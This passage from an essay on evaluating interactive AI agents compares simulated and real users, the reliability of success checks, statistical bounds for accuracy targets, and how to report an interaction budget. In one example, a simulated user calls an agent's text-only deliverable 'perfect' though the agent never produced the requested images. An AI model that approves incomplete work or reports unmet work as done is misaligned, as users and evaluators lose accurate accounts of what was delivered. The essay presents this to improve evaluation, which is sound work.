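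The simulated customers made the agent's work easier partly by volunteering information. Of the messages real people wrote, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of those GPT-4o wrote as a simulated customer. In one example, a person returning an air purifier typed little more than a name and a postcode, failed the identity check, and later could not say which order the item belonged to. That conversation took eight turns, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer in full sentences, finished in three. A five-turn cap would therefore have cut off only the person's conversation. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the pattern, so it can't be used to estimate an average.

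To compare simulated users, the researchers combine six scores into a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour: style, how much information each message contains, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each of these averages the scores for several countable habits. If a habit appears in a share *m* of the model's messages and a share *h* of people's, its score is

100 × 2 min(*m*, *h*)/(*m* + *h*).

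GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares the ratings that people and models gave the agent afterwards. On the whole index, one group of people, compared with the others, scored 92.7, and the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

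The fifth score matters most for measuring accuracy, and it can differ from the rest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 28th of the 31 models on the index, yet the agent's success rates with it differed from its success rates with people by only about 8 percentage points on average, which is no more than the difference between groups of people. GPT-5.1 ranked fourth, but its difference was 17 points.

Telling a model to act more like a person did not fix the problem. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. It became less polite, as intended, but sounded unsure in 13% of its messages, about twice the human rate. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average difference in success rates grew from 18 points to 29.

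The study also casts doubt on what the success rate measures. τ-bench counts a task as a success if the database ends in the expected state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Given the 63.6% success rate, this implies that people would have passed a similar share of conversations, about 68%, but disagreed with the automatic check on nearly half of them. Neither judgment is fully reliable. A customer may not notice a wrong entry in the database, a correct refusal can pass the check and still leave the customer without a refund, and some of τ-bench's stored outcomes are known to be faulty. The meaning of a target such as "90% of tasks completed" therefore depends on whether people or the database check determine success.

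The participants were paid to play a role, lived in the United States and mostly spoke English as their main language. The researchers used GPT-5 to screen out careless participants. In a trial on 51 conversations, it rejected six of the 40 that a human reviewer had passed. If the screening removed some participants who were awkward but not careless, the 63.6% may understate how hard real customers are to serve.

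### How people respond to a wrong plan

*From Questions to Decisions*, by Tang, Fan and colleagues, shows more precisely where people and simulated users differ. It introduces Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks in which the answerer holds facts that are missing from the request and the records. For 22 of the tasks, 19 people played the answerer in 79 sessions. Each had a list of the missing facts and could see whether a proposed plan would work. They answered questions from an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and accepted or rejected its plans. The agent could revise a rejected plan twice.

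In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, people rejected it or hinted at a problem but did not state the fact that would correct it. An uncalibrated simulated user, a language model given only the facts and the rules for answering, left the fact out 7% of the time. The people had the facts in front of them but may not always have seen which one mattered.

People's replies were shorter than the simulated user's (24 characters on average against 35) but disclosed slightly more facts (1.36 against 1.24). The agent's first plan was unworkable in 32.9% of sessions with people and 48.5% with the simulated user, but its final plan was unworkable slightly more often with people (7.6% against 6.1%). Testing with this simulated user would therefore have made the agent's first plan look worse than it was with people, and its recovery from mistakes look slightly better.

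Tang and colleagues then built a calibrated simulated user. For each reply, a program samples a type of reaction at the rates observed in people, one call to a language model selects the facts to disclose, and another call writes the reply at a typical human length. The simulated user left out the correcting fact in 48% of replies to wrong plans. Its match with human behaviour is partly due to fitting, because about half of the 321 human replies used for the comparison came from the participants whose behaviour set the rates.

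These are the results of four models with the calibrated user on all 43 tasks:

| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | First plan optimal | Final plan unworkable | Final plan optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 28% | 42% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 16% | 44% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 16% | 44% | 51% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0% | 58% | 19% |

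GPT-6.1 Sol asked twice as many questions as Gemini 3.8 Flash and started well ahead, but after up to two rejections the top three models were almost level. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet rejections cut its share of unworkable plans from 98% to 58%. An evaluator who counted only questions would miss those rejections and greatly understate GLM's interaction budget. No model produced a workable final plan on more than 58% of the tasks, so we can't say how many interactions any of them would need to reach even a modest target such as 70%.

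Asking more questions would not necessarily have helped. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions per task. It learned 37% of the facts that affected the best plan and 39% of the similar-sounding facts that did not affect it.

Calibration changed the replies much more than the results. On the 24 smaller tasks, DeepSeek's final plan was optimal in 17 cases and unworkable in three with the uncalibrated user, compared with 20 and four with the calibrated one. With one run per task, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

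### What withheld facts could do to a budget

To see how much the difference between 7% and 43% could matter, suppose an agent needs three facts and each request obtains one of them with probability *p*, independently of other requests. The agent then needs 3/*p* requests on average.

| Requests that fail | Average requests for three facts | Requests for a 95% chance of all three |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3.2 | 4 |
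| 43% | 5.3 | 9 |

The average number of requests rises by about two, but the budget needed to meet a 95% target more than doubles because it has to allow for runs of bad luck.

These numbers are only illustrative. The 43% describes how people reacted to wrong plans, not how they answered direct questions, and an agent in Ask2Decide can submit only three plans.

Requests are not independent either, since some people may habitually hold back facts. In the extreme case, 43% of people never state the correcting fact and the other 57% always do. Three requests are then enough for the second group, but no budget reaches the 95% target overall. Other factors reduce the number of requests needed. One reply can contain two facts, and an agent that has learned only that its plan is wrong can follow up with a specific question, which the participants were supposed to answer. To choose a budget, an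 evaluator would need to record how often a second or third request to the same person succeeds after the first has failed.

### Simulated corrections checked against real ones

Simulated corrections need a similar check, because a simulated user has to decide when to object as well as what to say. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) present software that turns a user's corrections into lasting rules for a coding agent. They trained and tested it largely with simulated users, so they checked their simulation against 790 moments from five AI researchers' work. The researchers had corrected the agent at 357 of these moments and had not at the other 433, which were comparable.

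The simulation was good at judging when to make a correction. It made one at 95.3% of the moments when the researcher had, and stayed silent at 94.0% of the others. Its precision was 86.4%, which gives an F1 score of 0.906. It was less accurate about what the correction should be. When the researcher had made a correction, the simulated one expressed the same preference only 66.8% of the time, so an agent that learned from these corrections would often learn something the user had not asked for.

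Even the timing may be less accurate in ordinary use, because corrections made up 45% of the moments by design and are probably much rarer in a normal session. If a person corrects the agent at 10 moments out of 100, the simulation would, at the rates above, reproduce 9.5 of those corrections and add 5.4 at moments when the person would have said nothing. It would produce about 15 corrections instead of 10.

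Zhou, Guo and colleagues also looked at whether people have to repeat themselves. From two months of one person's work with coding agents, they collected 142 cases in which the user's correction could be matched to an agent's mistake. They turned 19 of these into new tasks with 29 checks on the user's preferences, such as deleting temporary files before finishing. Six models satisfied 31.6% of the checks without being told the preferences and 55.0% when the prompt listed all of them. Rules with explicit conditions and an automatic check raised the rate to 70.1%.

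Even with the user's preferences in the prompt, the agents went against them in 45% of the checks, and the user would have had to notice and object again. The rates come from one person, and the researchers chose preferences that had repeatedly caused trouble. They are still a reason to be cautious about assuming that one correction settles a matter, and a budget for a single task does not count repeated corrections across tasks.

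### Whether a flawed simulated user can still rank systems

If a simulated user inflates every agent's success by about the same amount, it will still rank the agents correctly, which is all a developer needs to choose between them. Testing against a fixed target requires accurate scores as well, because 78% in simulation and 64% with people fall on different sides of a 70% threshold. The evidence on whether simulated users preserve the ranking is mixed.

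Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested six simulated users on tasks from 351 real sessions in which people had built apps, games and other products with an agent. They ranked nine agents by how satisfied each simulated user seemed, then compared each ranking with one based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent. They measured agreement with *Kendall's τ* (unrelated to τ-bench), which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. The best simulated user, from an earlier project called SimulatorArena, scored 0.67. This means it ordered 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly, while guessing would get about 18 right.

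Resembling people more closely did not produce a better ranking. The researchers' simulated user, running on Claude Sonnet 5, scored higher than SimulatorArena's on matching the general behaviour of real users and on keeping to the goals and requirements of the particular user it was imitating. Its ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.44, with 26 of 36 pairs in agreement.

The defence also assumes that the bias is the same for every agent. In one example, a simulated user asked two agents for a package for a video channel, including a logo and a banner. One agent produced the image files. The other supplied only text prompts for an image generator. The simulated user called both results perfect. A test that relied on its approval would record both agents as having met the target and would count no further interactions for the second, which had not met it.

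Existing checks on simulated users can miss such faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults in simulated users, including approving broken work, stopping too early and favouring one agent. The checking methods from four earlier studies each caught between zero and six, and none caught the favouritism. The method based on the User-Sim Index caught no faults. The researchers' own set of measures caught all ten, but they designed both the faults and the measures, and they counted a fault as caught if any one measure fell reliably.

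Other late-2026 work tries to make simulated users match people's results as well as their behaviour. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared simulated customers with 483 human conversations, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer without a persona, the agent's success rate was off by 21 percentage points. The persona that made Gemini sound most natural increased this error to 34 points. Their method, CUE, learns from recorded conversations how people differ from language models and turns this into instructions for the simulated user. CUE reduced the error to 12 points with Gemini, but with the small model Llama 3.1 8B the error was at least 32 points, compared with 21 without a persona.

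CUE therefore needs to be rechecked for each model that plays the user. Kantharuban and Mueller also did not test whether a better match in success rates leads to a better ranking of agents. *KnowSim* (2026) examines ranking more directly, by testing whether a simulated user ranks different versions of a conversation in the same order as people do.

### What records of real use can show

People who use a deployed agent have their own goals, so records of their sessions avoid the artificiality of role-playing. These records also show how widely the amount of interaction varies. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues drew on two sets of real sessions for their planted-fault tests. The median number of user messages was seven in the set of shorter sessions and 26 in the set of longer projects, where the middle 80% of sessions ranged from eight to 65. A single average would describe few of these sessions well.

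Evaluators can also use real sessions to correct interaction counts from simulations. In these product-building tasks, the researchers' basic simulated user sent more messages than real users did, whereas in the air purifier example the simulated customer needed fewer, so no single conversion factor can turn simulated counts into real ones. One of their simulated users also wrote messages containing code about three and a half times as often as real users. In one session it told the agent which line to fix, while the real user had only complained that the program was not updating. Such help makes each interaction more useful to the agent than it would be with an ordinary user.

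Message counts don't measure how accurate the finished work was. Users add requirements as they go, there is no stored answer to check the work against, and a user may end the session because the work is good enough or because they have given up. The satisfaction score that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues use for ranking adds a point when a user accepts the work and also when the session ends, so a user who quits in frustration still raises the score.

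How researchers select sessions can also make a rate meaningless. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds simulated users from 89 recorded coding sessions and includes a session only if the user objected to at least one of the agent's actions. This is sensible for studying how people object, but it means the sessions can't be used to estimate how often people object.

Even a complete log of corrections would not be enough to calculate accuracy, because users may miss errors. Suppose two agents each complete 1,000 jobs, and users correct each agent 100 times. The first agent got 100 jobs wrong, and users caught every error. The second got 400 wrong, and users caught a quarter of the errors. If every correction works, the first agent ends with 100% accuracy and the second with 70%, although both have a correction rate of 10%.

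How often an agent asks for help is just as ambiguous. An agent that seldom asks may rarely need help, or it may fail to notice when it does. Similarly, if users correct an agent less over time, the agent could have improved or the users could have stopped checking. To tell these apart, someone has to check a sample of the jobs in which nobody intervened.

A log also covers only the amount of help people actually gave. If users corrected an agent twice per job and an audit found 92% of finished jobs correct, that would give one point on the budget-accuracy curve, but would not show whether one correction per job would have been enough for 90%, or whether any number would have reached 99%. Comparing jobs that received one correction with jobs that received three does not answer this, because people tend to correct more when the job is harder or the agent is doing badly.

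## How an interaction budget should be reported

Evaluators need to state whether the number of questions is an average or a limit, whether the accuracy figure leaves out cases that the assistant handed over, and whether the replies came from a program that knew every answer. Without these details, "the assistant reaches 95% accuracy with three questions" could describe many different systems. Evaluators also need to give enough data for readers with a different target to work out the budget they need.

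### What to report, and why

1. The target accuracy and whether it covers each case, all cases together or only those the system decides itself, since a system can meet one of these targets and miss the others. If the system hands cases over, readers also need its coverage.
2. The whole budget-accuracy curve, starting at zero interactions. Readers have different targets, and the curves of two systems can cross.
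3. Interactions-to-target, with its spread. A system that averages two questions may ask two every time, or none in most cases and ten in the rest.
4. The share of cases that never reach the target. A mean hides them, as the 20-click cap does in image segmentation, and a larger budget can't help with them.
5. Who answered, and how often they were wrong. A budget measured with an oracle may be too small for people, who often leave out facts.
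6. What counts as one interaction, and how long it takes. One message can contain several questions, as often happened in the customer-service tests by Zhang and colleagues.
7. Which exchanges were exempt from the count. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to identify these exchanges. It agreed with human labels 91% of the time, and every disagreement affected whether a message counted.

Measuring the answerer's mistakes takes work even when the answerer is a program. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, with a language model as the user. Two other models checked 19,390 of the simulated user's replies and flagged 6.3% for contradicting the available information or adding important unsupported details. Two people then reviewed 60 flagged and 60 unflagged replies. They confirmed about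 half of the flags and found no errors in the unflagged replies. The true error rate may therefore be nearer 3%, although several per cent of the unflagged replies could still contain errors, since people checked only 60 of them.

The share of flagged replies ranged from 0.4% with one agent to 24% with another. A simulated user's error rate therefore depends on the system it is talking to, and evaluators should measure it separately for each system.

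### Four reference points

A report of accuracy with questions should also include the system's accuracy without questions and its accuracy with full information, so that readers can see how much asking improved accuracy and how much it could have.

A third comparison is with asking about randomly chosen cases at the same rate. Suppose a system has accuracy *a* if it never asks and *b* if it asks about every case. If it asks about a random share *r* of cases, its expected accuracy is

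*a* + *r*(*b* − *a*).

Evaluators can therefore calculate this reference point from two test runs. If a system does no better than it, the system's rule for deciding when to ask is no better than chance.

The last reference point is asking only about the cases that the system would otherwise get wrong. Choosing those cases requires the stored answers, which a deployed system doesn't have, so an ask rule can fall short of this reference point without being bad. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) similarly compares a classifier with an ideal ordering of its cases. It attributes the gap to inherently uncertain cases, the model's imperfect fit and poor ranking. Of these, a better ask rule can fix only the ranking.

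### How many test cases a target needs

A system with a true accuracy of 99% gets *n* cases in a row right with probability 0.99^*n*. This probability first drops below 5% at *n* = 299, so 299 cases without an error are enough to show at least 99% accuracy with 95% confidence. A system below the target would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

Each error raises the number of cases required:

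| Errors in the test | Cases to show 90% | Cases to show 95% | Cases to show 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

A system that makes three errors in 500 cases has an observed accuracy of 99.4%, but this result supports a claim of only about 98.5%, because a system with a true accuracy of 98.5% would make three or fewer errors roughly one time in twenty.

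A good system can easily fail the smallest possible test. With a true accuracy of 99.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. If the evaluator plans for 1,049 cases and allows five errors, its chance of passing rises to about 57%.

Only cases the system decides count towards these numbers. To show 99% selective accuracy at 40% coverage, an evaluator needs about 750 cases, because the system will decide only about 300 of them. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) likewise gives a bound that depends on the number of accepted cases, and warns that estimates become unstable when coverage is very low.

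The cases must also be independent, so 100 tasks run three times each do not count as 300 independent cases. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times and calculated their intervals by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's 20 runs together. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs, with a 95% interval from 62.8% to 70.2%. Treating the 10,140 runs as independent would have made the interval about a quarter as wide.

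### Setting the ask rule on separate data

Most ask rules have a threshold, such as "ask if confidence is below 80%". Some thresholds will meet the target on the test cases by luck. An evaluator who tries many thresholds on those cases, and keeps the one that meets the target with the fewest questions, is more likely to pick one of these.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, set thresholds on 200 synthetic cases so that at most 5% of the accepted cases were errors, then tested the thresholds on 5,000 new cases. The error rate among accepted cases exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. They saw no such failures when they instead required an exact binomial bound, corrected for the number of thresholds tried. But this rule accepted far fewer cases. With a 5% limit it accepted almost none, and with a 10% limit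 it accepted 55% in the easiest setting, where the uncorrected rule accepted 98%.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) properly separates its data. It uses one set of images to train a classifier, others to build its confidence scores and list candidate thresholds, another 1,000 to choose among the thresholds, and 10,000 for the final test. It compares 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, and corrects the bounds for all of them. With this correction, a rule picked from the 315 needs 171 accepted cases without an error to show 95% accuracy, while a single rule fixed in advance needs only 59.

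Gogulapati also reports the target, the statistical bound and the observed error rate separately. With a 5% error limit and all 1,000 images used to choose the threshold, the best score accepted 84.8% of the test images, with an error rate of 2.05% on those. With only 250 images, no threshold could be certified at that limit for two of the five scores. The paper lists them as "not certified" and leaves their error rate undefined, since a system that accepts nothing has not shown that it makes no errors.

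These guarantees hold only if future cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. When Zhou and Wang set thresholds on some synthetic groups of cases and tested them on others, even the corrected rules exceeded the error limit in 9% to 30% of trials. In a test of detecting AI-generated images, a single threshold let through at most 2% of fakes from two image generators but 23% to 30% from two others. Evaluators should therefore say where their cases came from and give results for each important group. Zhou and Wang also recommend stating the type of bound, the confidence level and how the data were split.

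### Choosing the budget without fooling yourself

The same problem arises when an evaluator picks the smallest budget that meets the target on the test data. Suppose the target is 90% and a system's true accuracy is 87% with two questions allowed, 89% with three and 91% with four. If the evaluator tests each budget on a separate set of 200 cases, two questions will meet the target by luck about 12% of the time, and three about 38%. The evaluator will pick too small a budget about 45% of the time and too large a one about 14% of the time. The risk of picking too small a budget grows with the number of too-small budgets tested, because each one may meet the target by luck.

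The simplest remedy is to choose the budget on development cases and then test only that budget on new ones. An evaluator can also test several budgets on the same data by starting with the largest, moving to the next smaller one whenever the 95% bound meets the target, and stopping at the first failure. The chance of wrongly approving any budget is then at most 5%, because the evaluator would first have to wrongly approve the largest one that truly misses the target. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) describes this kind of fixed-order testing for thresholds.

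Evaluators should disclose choices they made after the test. Zhang and colleagues kept about a fifth of their tasks for development, but acknowledge that they chose their illustrative penalty of three points per unit of attention only after the evaluation. They also report reward and attention separately, so readers can apply a different penalty.

### Success once and success every time

Several of the agent tests described earlier count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 70% chance of success, at least one of three succeeds 97.3% of the time, but all three succeed only 34.3% of the time. The first figure is useful if something, such as a set of software tests, can recognise the right result. But a customer who is refunded the wrong amount does not benefit if another attempt would have been right.

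The difference is large in practice, as these results from Li and colleagues show:

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts | Tasks solved in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

Kimi-K3 has the highest score for solving a task at least once and by far the lowest for solving it every time. The last column is based on the number of tasks each model solved in all 20 attempts. The paper's headline figure for Kimi-K3 is higher, 17.6%, because it is calculated by raising each task's success rate to the 20th power, so a task solved 19 times out of 20 still counts as 36% of a solved task.

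Average success over single attempts is the right score for a target such as "95% of claims correct", where each claim is processed once. Success in every attempt matters when the same job recurs and has to work each time. If an evaluator allows retries, the interaction count should include the questions from every attempt.

### When the people checking make mistakes

A deployed system has no stored correct answers to compare its results with, so people have to check a sample of them. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, study how to do this with few human labels. They group a model's answers by its stated confidence, check a random sample from each group and weight the results by group size. The accuracy estimate is valid even if the confidence is badly calibrated, because the confidence is used only to form the groups.

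In a simulated audit of GPT-5.5, which got 80.5% of a set of exam questions right, 200 checks gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points when each group's share of the checks matched its size. A plain random sample would give about 2.8 points, and equal numbers of checks per group gave 4.6, so grouping helps only a little here and can increase the error. Using a second model as the judge saved human labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on these questions, even under favourable assumptions.

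Choi and colleagues also work out what happens if the human checkers make mistakes. Let θ be the system's true accuracy, *s* the share of right results that people accept and *f* the share of wrong results that they accept. The share they accept overall is

*s*θ + *f*(1 − θ).

Suppose the people checking a system's results accept 97.5% of them. The system's true accuracy is 95% if they accept 99.5% of correct results and 60% of wrong ones, but 99.5% if they accept 98% of correct results and no wrong ones. We can't tell which accuracy is right without knowing the checkers' error rates.

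If the error rates are known, solving the formula for θ gives the true accuracy. But someone has to estimate those rates from results already known to be right or wrong. If the checkers accept 98% of 200 right results, the standard error of that share is about one percentage point. This uncertainty alone is too large to confirm a 99% target, however many further results people check. Choi and colleagues derive these corrections but do not test them on real reviewers.

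*BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) applies a similar approach to routine data curation. Language-model agents extract facts such as a battery's chemistry from web pages and papers, and experts review those the agents have low confidence in. If the system accepts 80% of the facts without review and 2% of those are wrong, the overall error rate is 1.6%, provided the experts make no mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues say they report the full curve of error rate against coverage, which is the right thing to publish because it lets others choose their own confidence threshold. However, the paper contains neither the curve nor any measured error rates, so readers can't tell how much review a given target requires. Its estimate of human effort also counts only the low-confidence facts, although a reviewer has to sign off on the whole record before export.

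### A specimen report

The hypothetical system below enters employees' expense claims into a company's accounts and can ask the employee questions. When allowed two questions, it gets 95% of the test claims right, but 30 errors in a sample of 600 mean we can be confident only that its true accuracy is at least 93.3%. It therefore needs a limit of three questions to meet its 95% target.

| Item | Result |
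|---|---|
| Target | At least 95% of all claims correct, with 95% confidence; the system hands none over |
| Test cases | 600 claims drawn at random from one company's claims in 2026, one run each |
| Ask rule | Threshold set on 300 other claims |
| Accuracy by number of questions allowed | None: 78.0%; one: 89.5%; two: 95.0%; three: 97.0%; five: 97.2% |
| Lower 95% bounds, tested from the largest limit down | Five: 95.8%; three: 95.6%; two: 93.3% (misses the target) |
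| Interactions-to-target | A limit of three questions per claim |
| Questions used at that limit | None on 40% of claims, one on 25%, two on 20%, three on 15%; mean 1.1 |
| Claims wrong at every limit | 12 of 600 (2.0%) |
| Answerer | A simulated employee; in 200 replies checked by hand, 8 were wrong and 12 gave no usable information |
| What counts as one interaction | One message containing one question |
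| Time per interaction | Mean 30 seconds, median 22, measured with 20 real employees |
| Exempt exchanges | One compulsory confirmation per claim, about 5 seconds |
| Corrections | None; employees do not see the entry before the system files it |
| Full-information score | 98.3% |
| Asking about a random 60% of claims | 89.7%, calculated from 78.0% without questions and 97.5% when asking about every claim |
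| Asking only about claims it would get wrong | 98.2%, with questions on 22% of claims |
| Correct in all of five repeated runs, three questions allowed | 549 of 600 (91.5%) |
| Who judged the results | Two accountants separately, with a third settling disagreements |

These results support the following statement: "With 95% confidence, the system gets at least 95% of this company's expense claims right when it can ask a simulated employee up to three questions per claim (1.1 on average, plus one compulsory confirmation). The simulated employee gives a wrong answer about 4% of the time."
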